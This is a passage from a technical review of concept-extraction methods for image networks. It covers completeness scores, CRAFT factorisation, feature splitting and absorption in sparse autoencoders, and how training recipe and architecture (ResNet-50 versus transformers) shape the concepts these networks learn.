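The definition uses the best possible decoder from concept scores to activations. Adding a concept to an existing set can therefore never lower the ideal score, because the decoder can ignore it. The definition does not determine how quickly the score rises. In the odd-or-even example, the score stays at 0 until the set includes the last feature, so an analyst who stopped adding concepts because the first few made no difference would miss the explanation.

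A few concepts can be enough for a simple task. Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and measured a completeness of 0.97. Since chance is 50%, the four concepts alone give an accuracy of about 89%.

A task with 50 animal classes took more concepts. Yeh and colleagues requested 70 and removed one of any pair whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, which left 53. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. Almost a quarter of the requested concepts were near-copies of others, so the requested count overstated the number of distinct patterns found. The 50 classes also share one set of 53 concepts. A grass texture, for example, matters for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The total is therefore not comparable with MCD's five or so concepts for a single class.

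Yeh and colleagues also built artificial images for which the right number of concepts is known. Each image contains up to 15 shapes, but only five of the shapes affect the labels, so a set of concepts that covers those five gains nothing from a sixth. When each method had to return exactly five concepts, participants who looked at the results recognised all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, compared with 3.9 on average with PCA, 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. Some of the rival methods had returned the same shape more than once. Yeh and colleagues' method also had the highest completeness when plotted against the number of concepts, for both the artificial images and the animals. This is expected because the method trains its concept directions to raise completeness, and a version without that training did much worse.

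The two kinds of completeness can level off at different numbers of concepts. Once the correct class has the highest score on nearly every image, more concepts may still raise η but can hardly improve accuracy. A network can therefore need many more concepts to look complete by η than by accuracy.

### Factorising activations into parts

CRAFT, the method with which Fel and colleagues traced the "shovel" mistake, also requires the analyst to choose a count. It starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, and cuts random crops from them. It enlarges each crop to full size, runs it through the network, and averages the activations over positions. The results form a matrix *A* with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

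½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative entries in *U* or *W*.

Each column of *W* is a concept direction, so the number of columns is the number of concepts. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues show six concepts, which they interpret as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

A two-dimensional example shows why this gives parts where PCA tends to give wholes. Let the first axis stand for wheels and the second for windows. One crop shows only a wheel, (1,0), another only a window, (0,1), and a third shows both, (1,1). PCA, without first subtracting the average, ranks the direction (1,1) first, which amounts to the whole car. Its second direction has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is (1,−1), or "wheel without window". It then rebuilds the wheel crop as half of each direction, with the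 two window components cancelling out. (Subtracting the average swaps the order of the two directions but does not change them.)

Non-negative factorisation can only add its directions together, so if one direction included some window, every use of it would add window to the result, and no other direction could remove it. To reproduce the wheel crop exactly, it therefore needs a direction for wheels alone, and the same holds for windows. Both methods return two concepts with the same span and hence the same completeness, but non-negative factorisation returns two parts, while the other method returns a whole and a contrast.

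Real activations rarely include such pure examples, and Fel and colleagues note that the factorisation is generally not unique. The algorithm finds a local optimum, and changing the number of concepts requires a new fit, which can change all of them. CRAFT also needs non-negative activations. The last layer of a ResNet-50 produces these but the last layer of a Swin transformer does not, so CRAFT in its original form cannot be used to compare the two.

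To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their amounts in *U* by random numbers between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network, and records how the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the score's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. It includes effects the concept has only in combination with others. The ranking makes extracting too many concepts less harmful, because an analyst can ignore those that barely affect the class score.

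CRAFT can also refine a concept without changing the number of concepts for the whole class. When a concept is hard to understand, the analyst takes the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where patterns that later merge may still be separate. Fel and colleagues tested the resulting sub-concepts with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who had to find the odd one out among five crops.

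| Task | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop, original concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop, sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept as the better match for a crop | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The experts' improvement in the first task could be due to chance, but the others' improvement probably isn't. The preference in the last row is clear, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller group of more similar crops will usually look like a better match for any of its members. The same preference would probably appear after each further split. CRAFT has no rule for when to stop splitting, so the analyst stops when a concept feels clear. Sub-concepts also come from a different layer, so they could be narrower because of the split or because of the layer.

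### Wider dictionaries, splitting and absorption

Fel describes concept extraction in general as dictionary learning, in which a method rebuilds activations from a list of learned directions. Sparse autoencoders apply this idea with much longer lists. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of non-negative amounts *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary entries to form a reconstruction x̂. A common training objective is

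‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the amounts, which favours using few entries. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest amounts. The number of concepts is now the dictionary size, or width, which is often in the tens of thousands. One dictionary usually covers all images rather than a single class.

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, partly because it covers patterns that a smaller one misses. But many of the extra entries are only finer versions of existing ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on language models in which doubling the dictionary size produced new concepts in only a third of the larger dictionary's entries.

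In feature splitting, several specialised entries replace one general entry. For example, separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks may replace an entry for punctuation marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general entry remains but stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific entry responds to them instead. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 entries on a small language model that writes children's stories. In the 300-entry dictionary, one entry responded to female words and names in general. In the 1,000-entry dictionary, the corresponding entry no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own entry.

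The L1 penalty is enough to cause absorption. For example, in a dictionary for dogs, let *d* be the direction for "dog" and *g* the direction for whatever distinguishes a golden retriever from other dogs, where *d* and *g* are perpendicular and have length 1. A photograph of a poodle gives the activation *d*, and one of a golden retriever gives *d* + *g*. If *d* and *g* have separate entries, representing the retriever takes 1 of each, so the penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor λ).

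Replacing *g* with a merged entry, (*d* + *g*)/√2, lowers the penalty. The merged entry also has length 1, and a coefficient of √2 on it alone reproduces the retriever exactly, so the retriever's penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The poodle's penalty stays at 1. If half the dogs in the data are golden retrievers, the average penalty falls from 1.5 to 1.21 with no loss of accuracy. But the "dog" entry no longer activates on any golden retriever. An analyst who looked at the images that activate it most strongly would see poodles and spaniels and have no reason to suspect that golden retrievers were missing.

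The saving depends on the hierarchy. If *g* also occurred without *d*, a dictionary with only *d* and the merged entry could not represent *g* alone, because it would have to subtract *d*. The saving also depends on the entries having a fixed length. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a version in which entries can have any length, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Dictionaries that keep the *k* largest amounts have no L1 penalty, but merging still frees one of the *k* places for another entry.

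### When splitting and absorption are optimal

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a condition that any two entries must satisfy for a dictionary to be a local optimum of the L1 objective. For entries 1 and 2 at an angle θ to each other, the amounts of entry 2 are first shifted and rescaled so that their average is 0 and "off" has the value −1. The condition is that −cos θ must lie within the range of these rescaled values when entry 1 is off.

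Whenever "dog" is off, "golden retriever" is off too, so the range in this condition shrinks to the single value −1. This requires cos θ = 1, so the two entries point in the same direction and are the same entry. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" entry that responds to all dogs and a separate "golden retriever" entry.

Mutually exclusive entries easily meet the condition. While "poodle" is off, "golden retriever" may be on or off, so its range is wide. Several mutually exclusive entries are stable at any angle if each is off at least half the time. Splitting and absorption are both failures that meet the condition by making entries exclusive. Splitting gives each breed its own entry, while absorption turns "dog" into "dog of any other breed".

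The same theory predicts that splitting has no natural stopping point. If a photograph activates two entries, a third entry that points exactly along the photograph's activation vector can reproduce that vector with less total activation. With enough entries, one optimal solution gives every data point its own entry, although points in the same direction can share one.

Splitting can occur without a hierarchy in the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed 1,000-entry dictionary had a lower training loss than the best two-entry dictionary for a wide range of penalty weights.

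The theory covers an idealised objective, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It does fit at least one real dictionary, trained on the language model GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 frequently active entries, no pair violated the condition on text like the training data, but some pairs did on computer code and on French and German text. The lack of a general "dog" entry in a wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence about the network, because the objective would produce the same gap whether or not the network represents dogs in general.

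### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka dictionaries to keep general entries intact. They order the entries and choose several cut-offs, for example after the first 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The training objective adds up the reconstruction errors at all the cut-offs, so the first 100 entries are trained to reconstruct every activation as well as they can without the others.

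In the dog example, suppose the first cut-off includes *d* but no entry for golden retrievers. If the "dog" entry is inactive on a golden retriever, the squared error at this cut-off is 2, the full squared length of *d* + *g*. If it activates with a value of 1, only *g* is missing and the squared error is 1. Absorption therefore increases the error at this cut-off. When "dog" is active, a later entry only has to supply *g*, so it doesn't need to include a copy of *d*.

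On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed absorption, but the Matryoshka version recovered the true directions almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model, Matryoshka dictionaries with an average of 40 active entries had much less absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. As they grew, they tended to maintain or improve their performance on practical tasks, while other designs got worse.

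This only partly solves the problem. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, note that researchers usually identify a parent and child by checking that the parent is active whenever the child is. They found unrelated pairs that pass this check, such as a "parent" for times and days whose "child" responds to the names of political parties. They report the same problem in Matryoshka dictionaries, and propose also requiring both entries to point towards the child concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* raises the more basic concern that nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, so finding one there does not show that the network uses it.

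Absorption may also be less hierarchical than the dog example suggests. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on a task about the first letters of words. In one dictionary, 99.99% of the entries that took over cases from a letter's entry were not special cases of it. About half of the words they responded to did not begin with that letter. If overlaps like these are common, a method designed for parent-child pairs will correct only some of the gaps.

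### Evidence from image networks

Most of this evidence comes from language models, where categories can be clear-cut, such as whether a word begins with "s". Image patches have blurrier categories and a spatial arrangement, so the results may differ for vision networks.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also varied both the width and the sparsity of dictionaries for an image network. They used DINOv3 to represent each photograph from ten ImageNet classes as a single vector of 768 numbers. Some of their dictionaries had 12,288 entries, 16 times the length of this vector. For each class, they ranked entries by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when an entry misses images of the class or responds to others. They then combined the top entries, requiring all of them to be active at once, and recorded how many entries the combination with the highest F1 contained.

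With the L1 penalty and a dictionary of 12,288 entries, the best single entry for "tench", a kind of fish, scored 0.446, and five entries together scored 0.768. Among dictionaries with similar numbers of active entries, wider ones tended to need fewer entries per class (rank correlation −0.68). In dictionaries that keep the *k* largest amounts, width made almost no difference, while the number of active entries explained much of the variation.

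This does not rule out the splitting account, in which a wider dictionary should break a class into more pieces. The test combines entries by requiring all of them to be active, and the pieces of a split class are rarely active together. If one entry responds to tench in water and another to tench in an angler's hands, requiring both would exclude nearly every photograph. In the sparsest dictionaries, F1 did typically fall when Zhang, Lin and colleagues added a second entry, and they suggest that sparse entries may cover different portions of a class. That is consistent with splitting but does not establish it. A more direct measure would be the number of entries needed to cover a class at each width, counting an image as covered if any one of them is active.

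Other work on image networks has used large dictionaries for different purposes. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses 24,576 entries for the image half of CLIP ViT-B/16, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and 32,768 for each of two larger CLIP models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trains dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activations on CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. Because each paper uses only one dictionary width per network, neither can show how concepts change as the width grows.

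None of these three studies measures absorption in an image network. ImageNet would suit such a test because its class hierarchy places golden retrievers under dogs. A researcher could find the entry in a small dictionary that best detects dogs, follow its counterparts through larger dictionaries, and check for which breeds they fail to activate. Comparing an ordinary dictionary with a Matryoshka one on the same activations would show whether nesting reduces absorption in image networks. Neither this test nor the DINOv3 experiment would show how dictionary width affects the spatial extent of concepts, because that requires vectors for individual patches rather than whole photographs.

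### Choosing a count

Since no single count suits every network, the safest approach is to extract concepts at many counts and report how the results change. Bussmann and colleagues describe training a range of dictionary sizes and evaluating each as the recommended practice for sparse autoencoders, though an expensive one. For methods such as MCD and CRAFT, which work on one class at a time with a handful of concepts, it costs much less. A reasonable procedure for comparing two networks would be:

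1. Use the same images, extraction method and type of layer for both networks, and treat each class separately.
2. Extract concepts at a series of counts, such as 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 for MCD, or widths that double each time for a sparse autoencoder. Repeat each extraction with several random seeds, because most methods start afresh at every count.
3. At each count, record η, the total number of dimensions and the η that a random subspace of that size would reach. Add accuracy-based completeness where possible, and the number of near-duplicate concepts.
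4. Measure spatial extent and semantic generality separately at each count. Where every position belongs to exactly one region, compare the relative sizes of the regions instead of their average, which the count already determines.
5. Plot each measure of breadth against the count and again against η, with the spread over classes and seeds.

If one network's concepts are larger at every count and every level of η, the choice of count cannot explain the difference. If the curves of concept size against count cross, the result depends on the count, and an analyst can report the range over which each network has larger concepts. For example, one network might have larger concepts up to about eight per class and smaller ones beyond that. An analyst who needs a single count for a figure can choose one from a range where the concepts change little across seeds and neighbouring counts, and show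 the curve beside the figure.

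## What changes when the same ResNet-50 is trained with a different recipe

Vielhaben and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models, providing the most direct evidence of how a training recipe affects concepts. The models share an architecture and learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs, so any difference between them comes from the recipe or from randomness in training. But the recipes differ in almost every setting, and the paper contains opposite answers about which model has the narrower concepts.

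### The two recipes

The original-recipe weights come from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. The improved-recipe weights come from timm, Ross Wightman's library of pretrained image models, which offers several sets for ResNet-50. Vielhaben and colleagues do not name the set they used, but they mention a multi-label loss. That rules out the weights described in Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, which were trained with the ordinary softmax loss.

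The most likely candidate is A1, the 600-epoch recipe from Wightman and colleagues. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* lists a multi-label loss for it, and timm's *archived changes* mention A1 as the default for ResNet-50. Other recipes in the same paper also use this loss, so the identification is an inference.

| Setting | Original recipe | Improved recipe (A1) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training images | 90 | 600 |
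| Images per weight update (batch size) | 256 | 2,048 |
| Weight updates | about 450,000 | about 375,000 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | LAMB |
| Step size | 0.1, divided by 10 every 30 passes | 0.005, with a 5-pass warm-up and a smooth (cosine) decline |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Loss | softmax cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy for each class |
| Random crops and flips | yes | yes |
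| RandAugment (random distortions) | no | strength 7 |
| Mixup | no | 0.2 |
| CutMix | no | 1.0 |
| Repeated augmentation | no | yes |
| Label smoothing | no | 0.1 |
| Stochastic depth | no | 0.05 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.1% | 80.4% |

The softmax loss converts the 1,000 class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising the probability of one class lowers the total for the rest. Binary cross-entropy treats each class separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

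Mixup blends two whole photographs, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. The A1 recipe applies one of the two, chosen at random for each batch. With Mixup set to 0.2, the fainter photograph contributes less than 5% in more than half of the blends. With CutMix set to 1.0, every proportion is equally likely. If a picture is 70% beach wagon and 30% golden retriever, the usual targets are 0.7 and 0.3. A1 sets both targets close to 1, because a person could probably recognise both objects.

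Label smoothing lowers the target for a correct class from 1 to 0.9. Stochastic depth skips random blocks of the network during training, and repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of one photograph in the same batch. The improved recipe trains longer in the sense that it uses each photograph almost seven times as often, but it updates the weights about 17% fewer times because its batches are larger.

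### What the comparison found

On the ten ImageNet classes, the original-recipe model classifies 80% of test images correctly and the improved-recipe model 84%. Vielhaben and colleagues applied sparse subspace clustering to the last feature layer of each. For the class "beach wagon", an estate car, five concepts reach a completeness of η = 0.89 in the original-recipe model but 0.49 in the improved-recipe model. When they varied the number of concepts from 3 to 30 and averaged η over the ten classes, the improved-recipe model scored lower with 30 concepts than the original-recipe model did with three.

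Subspace size does not explain this gap. Both models have 2,048 feature dimensions, so a random subspace of a given size would score the same in each. With equal numbers of concepts, the two models' concepts also span roughly the same total number of dimensions.

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the improved-recipe model has a richer feature space. That is one possible reading, but η can also fall because the classifier's weights changed while the concepts stayed the same. For one training image, let φ̄ be the average feature vector, *p* the predicted probability of a class and *t* its target. Under both losses, the gradient for the class's weight vector *w* is

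(*p* − *t*) · φ̄.

With SGD, *w* is therefore a weighted sum of average feature vectors from the training images, plus a shrinking remainder of its random starting value. Images of beach wagons mostly have positive weights in the sum, and images that the model mistakes for beach wagons, such as minivans, have negative ones. So part of *w* may serve only to rule out minivans. MCD can easily miss that part because it extracts its concepts from images of beach wagons alone.

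The LAMB optimiser may add to the problem because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. This can give *w* large components along directions in which the feature vectors hardly vary, which lowers η but has little effect on any score.

A researcher could check both possibilities on the existing weights by calculating how much of the variation in the class score the concepts cover:

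1 − Var(*w*⊥ · φ̄) / Var(*w* · φ̄),

where *w*⊥ is the part of *w* outside the concepts. If this figure were near 1 over photographs of all classes, the missing half of *w* would hardly matter. If it were near 1 for beach wagons but much lower over all classes, the missing part would mainly serve to reject other classes. Only a low figure for the beach wagons themselves would support the idea that this class has a richer structure than five concepts can capture.

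### Which model has the narrower concepts

For the beach wagon images, Vielhaben and colleagues describe the original-recipe model's concepts as narrower: roughly, car body, windows, car roof, wheels and street. Three of the improved-recipe model's five concepts relate to broader views of the car. But in the summary that follows, they say the opposite, that the original-recipe model has the broader concepts.

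"Narrow" may mean different things in the two passages. The first is about activation maps, so there it refers to spatial extent. The summary directly follows the results on η, where each concept in the improved-recipe model holds a smaller share of the classifier's weights. For beach wagon, the average is 0.49/5, or about 0.10 per concept, compared with 0.18 in the original-recipe model. If "narrow" in the summary means a small share of the weights, both statements can be true.

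This reading does not fit all of the text. The summary also calls the Swin transformer's concepts broad and links this to its coarse attention windows, which would explain spatial extent rather than a share of the weights. Vielhaben and colleagues also write that the transformer and the original-recipe model have similar η curves, and that this agrees with how the two models' concepts look. But they had just said the transformer's concepts look like those of the improved-recipe model. Swapping the names of the two ResNets in the first passage would remove every inconsistency, so a mix-up is a serious possibility. Redrawing the maps with their public code would show whether the names were swapped.

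Even if the first passage is correct, which model ranks as having narrower concepts probably depends on how an analyst chooses the number of concepts. At five concepts each, the original-recipe model's concepts look narrower. To compare the models at equal completeness, the analyst would have to give the original-recipe model fewer than three concepts or the improved-recipe model more than 30, because their average η curves do not overlap between those counts. With only one or two concepts to cover most of the car, the original-recipe model would appear to have the broader ones.

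The maps may also exaggerate a difference in extent. MCD divides activations by the length of the longest feature vector in the image. Suppose two positions express only the wheel concept, with feature vectors of length 10 and 4. Their activations are 1.0 and 0.4, so an outline at 0.5 includes only the first. If the lengths were 10 and 8, the outline would include both. A recipe that makes feature vectors more equal in length would therefore make concepts look broader, even if the same positions expressed them. Dividing each vector by its own length would remove this effect.

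The difference in η is better supported because it covers ten classes, while Vielhaben and colleagues judged the difference in spatial extent by eye for only one class. They used one trained network per recipe, so the results do not show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

### Per-class loss and label smoothing

Vielhaben and colleagues single out the multi-label loss as the most notable difference between the recipes. Its effect on the last layer of a ResNet-50 is fairly well known. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They measured class separation as

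R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall),

where the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their average feature vectors. A value of 1 means that all images of a class have feature vectors in the same direction. The table shows five of the nine losses.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Spread within classes relative to spread between them | Cosine between weights and class means |
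|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 21.2 | 0.54 |
| Softmax with label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 9.0 | 0.52 |
| Binary, one per class | 77.9% | 0.427 | 7.0 | 0.52 |
| Softmax with dropout in the last layer | 77.5% | 0.461 | 9.7 | 0.74 |
| Softmax with extra weight decay in the last layer | 77.7% | 0.572 | 6.1 | 0.84 |

(The last column converts the mismatch that Kornblith and colleagues report into a cosine between the full matrices of weights and class means.)

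Label smoothing and the binary loss each pull the feature vectors of a class's images closer together. The extreme form of this effect is neural collapse, in which all training images of a class end up with nearly the same feature vector and the weight vectors line up with the class means. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) reviews evidence that neural collapse occurs late in training with both cross-entropy and squared-error losses.

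*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025) compared the binary and softmax losses on three small image datasets, using ResNet-50 and two other networks. In most cases, networks approached collapse faster with the binary loss. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) added a vision transformer and also found that the binary loss usually brought networks closer to collapse. In both papers, networks trained with SGD did not fully collapse on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three datasets.

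These findings don't by themselves explain the drop in η, because collapse could move η in either direction. In a fully collapsed network, the weight vector for beach wagon points from the average feature vector of all classes to the average for beach wagons. If these averages are (0,1) and (1,1), the weight vector points along (1,0), while every beach wagon has the feature vector (1,1). A concept along (1,1) then captures half of the weight vector's squared length, so η is 0.5 even though the class has only one pattern. If the average of all classes were near zero, the same concept would give an η close to 1.

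Collapse also concerns the average of the feature vectors over the 49 positions, not the individual vectors. Suppose one image has the vectors (2,0) and (0,2) at two positions, and another has (1,1) at both. Both images average to (1,1), but the first contains two separate patterns and the second contains one that covers everything. Class separation therefore cannot show whether concepts cover a large or small area.

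The table gives weak evidence that the loss alone does not cause the drop. The cosine between weights and class means is almost the same for the softmax and binary losses. Kornblith and colleagues also report the angles between the weight vectors of different classes, which imply that, with the binary loss, roughly 5% of each vector's squared length lies along a direction shared by all classes. Even if all of this lay outside the concepts, it would lower η by only about 0.05, far less than the 0.40 drop for beach wagon. But these networks learned from unmixed images, and the loss may behave differently with mixed ones.

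Vielhaben and colleagues also describe the improved-recipe model's concepts as specific, and this has some indirect support. Kornblith and colleagues froze their networks and trained new linear classifiers on the features to recognise 196 types of car. Accuracy was 60.3% with features from networks trained with the softmax loss, 56.1% with the binary loss and 54.8% with label smoothing. Training with the binary loss or label smoothing seems to discard detail that is not needed to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes. However, these results describe the features as a whole and do not show that any single concept responds to fewer classes.

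All of these effects occur late in the network. Kornblith and colleagues compared the activations of networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in about the last third of the blocks. MCD examines the last layer, where the loss has the most effect, so the concepts might be much more similar at an earlier layer.

### Mixed images and distortions

Random distortions are a less likely cause. When Kornblith and colleagues added AutoAugment, a set of distortions similar to RandAugment, to softmax training, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.7%, but class separation barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.353. They concluded that augmentation and changes to the last layer improve accuracy through different mechanisms. Distortions could still change the concepts without changing class separation.

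Mixed images could have a larger effect because they change both the picture and the target. With CutMix, a picture may contain only the rear half of a beach wagon, but the target probability under A1 is still near 1. A network can reach this target only if many parts of the car are each enough to identify it. Feature vectors over the door, roof and tailgate might then carry similar evidence for the class, and clustering would group them into one broad concept. Such a concept would fit the broader views of the car that Vielhaben and colleagues describe. This is only a hypothesis, since Kornblith and colleagues tested Mixup's effect on accuracy and not on class separation.

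With a recipe half as long as A1, Wightman and colleagues' best result was 79.85% with the binary loss and 79.31% with softmax. Part of the advantage came from setting the targets of both classes in a mixed image to 1, and they do not conclude that the binary loss is better when the targets are the same. The binary loss's effect on concepts may also depend on the targets for mixed images, which is a reason to consider the loss and the mixed images together.

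### Longer training and a different optimiser

The effect of longer training on class separation depends on the loss. In Kornblith and colleagues' networks, class separation peaked early and then fell under softmax, but levelled off or kept rising under the other losses. The improved recipe uses a binary loss and 600 passes, so its class separation may be higher than the 0.427 in the table.

*FastCAV* (2025) followed a ResNet-50 during ImageNet training and tested whether a linear classifier could detect labelled concepts in its activations. The share of detectable concepts rose as training progressed, although some that were easy to detect in early layers became harder to detect in later layers. A longer schedule could therefore add concepts, which would fit the idea of a richer feature space, but much of the increase may occur within the first 90 epochs. The study did not measure how broad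 the concepts were.

Researchers have studied the optimiser less than the loss, but it may matter as much. On CIFAR-100, the class means and weight vectors came close to their collapsed arrangement with AdamW, an optimiser related to LAMB, but not with SGD. If adaptive optimisers left *w* full of irrelevant directions, one would expect the opposite. But CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny images, so the result may not carry over to ImageNet.

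### An earlier comparison of training choices

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined how training choices affect concepts before MCD did. It compared the activation maps of single units with images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its strongest activations overlapped enough with the outlines. The paper measured a network's interpretability by the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector.

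AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was retrained several times on photographs of places, with one change each time. Different random starting weights led to similar numbers of concept detectors. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of distinct detectors.

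The batch normalisation result may reflect changes in single units more than changes in the concepts learned. Bau and colleagues also showed that rotating a layer's activations sharply reduces the number of detectors, even though the layer keeps all its information. They suggested that batch normalisation may make such rotations easier during training. MCD would not detect a pure rotation, because the concept subspaces and the weight vector would rotate together, leaving η unchanged. The recipe effects in *Network Dissection* and the 2023 comparison could therefore be entirely different.

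### Separating the causes

Recent studies with a fixed architecture have mostly varied the training data. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) trained the smaller ResNet-18, mainly on photographs of birds. Changing only the random seed made little difference to the concepts, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gap between the two ResNet-50 models. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds lowered performance by 25% but made the concepts only slightly more dissimilar, whereas adding photographs of cars had a much larger effect. No study seems to have varied only the loss or the augmentation and then measured the breadth of concepts.

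A first test would require no training, because PyTorch has published its own newer ResNet-50 weights. According to PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives*, the recipe keeps the softmax loss and uses SGD for 600 epochs with label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix. If five beach wagon concepts in this model also reached an η of only about 0.5, neither the binary loss nor LAMB would be necessary for the drop in η. An η near 0.9 would suggest that label smoothing, Mixup, CutMix and longer training are not enough to cause it.

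Isolating a single cause would take new networks. A suitable experiment would train 16 ResNet-50 models, one for each combination of four choices:

- softmax or binary loss
- plain or mixed images
- no label smoothing or a value of 0.1
- 100 or 600 passes

Everything else, including the optimiser, would stay fixed. One set of 16 would take about 43 days on a machine with four V100 graphics processors, based on the training times that Wightman and colleagues report.

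Testing every combination of A1's ingredients is safer than removing them one at a time. Kornblith and colleagues found that combining several of their losses and last-layer regularisers gave no more accuracy than using one, which suggests that they work in similar ways. If label smoothing and the binary loss also have the same effect on concepts, removing either one from A1 might change nothing, even though each has an effect when used without the other.

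The optimiser needs a separate comparison. Wightman and colleagues had trouble getting networks to converge with SGD and the binary loss, so the simplest design would compare SGD with LAMB under softmax. Repeating a few of the combinations with other random seeds would show how large a difference must be to count as an effect of the recipe.

Another experiment could test whether class separation itself changes the concepts. One of Kornblith and colleagues' losses computes scores by dividing the cosine between features and weights by a constant called the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770, while accuracy stayed at about 77.5%. Applying MCD to networks trained at different temperatures would show whether η and spatial extent change with class separation when accuracy, architecture and training images stay the same.

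## How convolutional networks and transformers differ in the concepts they form

The two ResNet-50 models have the same architecture but were trained differently. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train several architectures with the same recipe. Such experiments are rare because most researchers compare published weights, and each set of weights comes with its own recipe.

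### How much of the image one position can draw on

The receptive field of a position is the area of the photograph that can influence its feature vector. In a convolutional network, it starts small and grows with every layer. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) gives its width at the end of ResNet-50's four stages as 43, 99, 211 and 435 pixels. In a vision transformer with global attention, it covers the full 224-pixel width of the photograph from the first layer.

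A single position in ResNet-50's first stage therefore cannot respond to a whole car, while one in an early transformer layer could. By the last stage this limit is gone, because the receptive field is 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph. Nearby pixels probably still have more influence, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the feature vector along many more paths than pixels at its edge. A Swin transformer falls between the two designs, because its attention windows are small in the early layers.

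Attention also makes a concept's spatial extent harder to measure. If the patch over a car door takes in information from the patch over the wheel, a "wheel" concept may be active at both positions. Its map then covers more of the image than the wheel does.

Kowal and colleagues measured the size of image regions with similar feature vectors at different depths. They used 50 images per class and four layers per network. They clustered each image's feature vectors into segments at the last of these layers, then split each segment using the feature vectors from the previous chosen layer, and so on down to the earliest. Each time, they chose the number of segments using a standard score that compares distances within and between clusters. The table gives the average segment size as a percentage of the image area.

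| Network | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 3.5 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 4.2 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| MViT (transformer) | 7.5 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 10.0 | 24.4 | 35.8 | 54.1 |

Segments grow from left to right by construction, because each one lies inside a segment from the next layer. Differences between networks at the same depth are more informative. In the first layer, ViT-B's segments are more than twice as large as ResNet-50's, as one would expect if attention mixes information across the image early on. But ViT-B's coarser grid could account for some of the gap. With patches of 16 pixels, ViT-B has 14 by 14 positions, so its smallest possible segment covers 0.5% of the image. ResNet-50's first stage has 56 by 56 positions, so its smallest possible segment covers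 0.03%.

In the last layer the networks hardly differ. Two segments that divide an image between them average 50% of its area, whatever their shapes, so these figures mostly show that the clustering cut a typical image in two. (ViT-B's average can exceed 50% only if some images stayed whole or some segments dropped out of the average.)

### Whole objects, backgrounds and mixed sizes

Kowal and colleagues turned segments into concepts by following ACE's procedure of enlarging each segment and clustering the resulting activations. Across 50 ImageNet classes, the number of concepts per class fell to about two in the last layer of both convolutional networks and transformers, typically the object and its surroundings.

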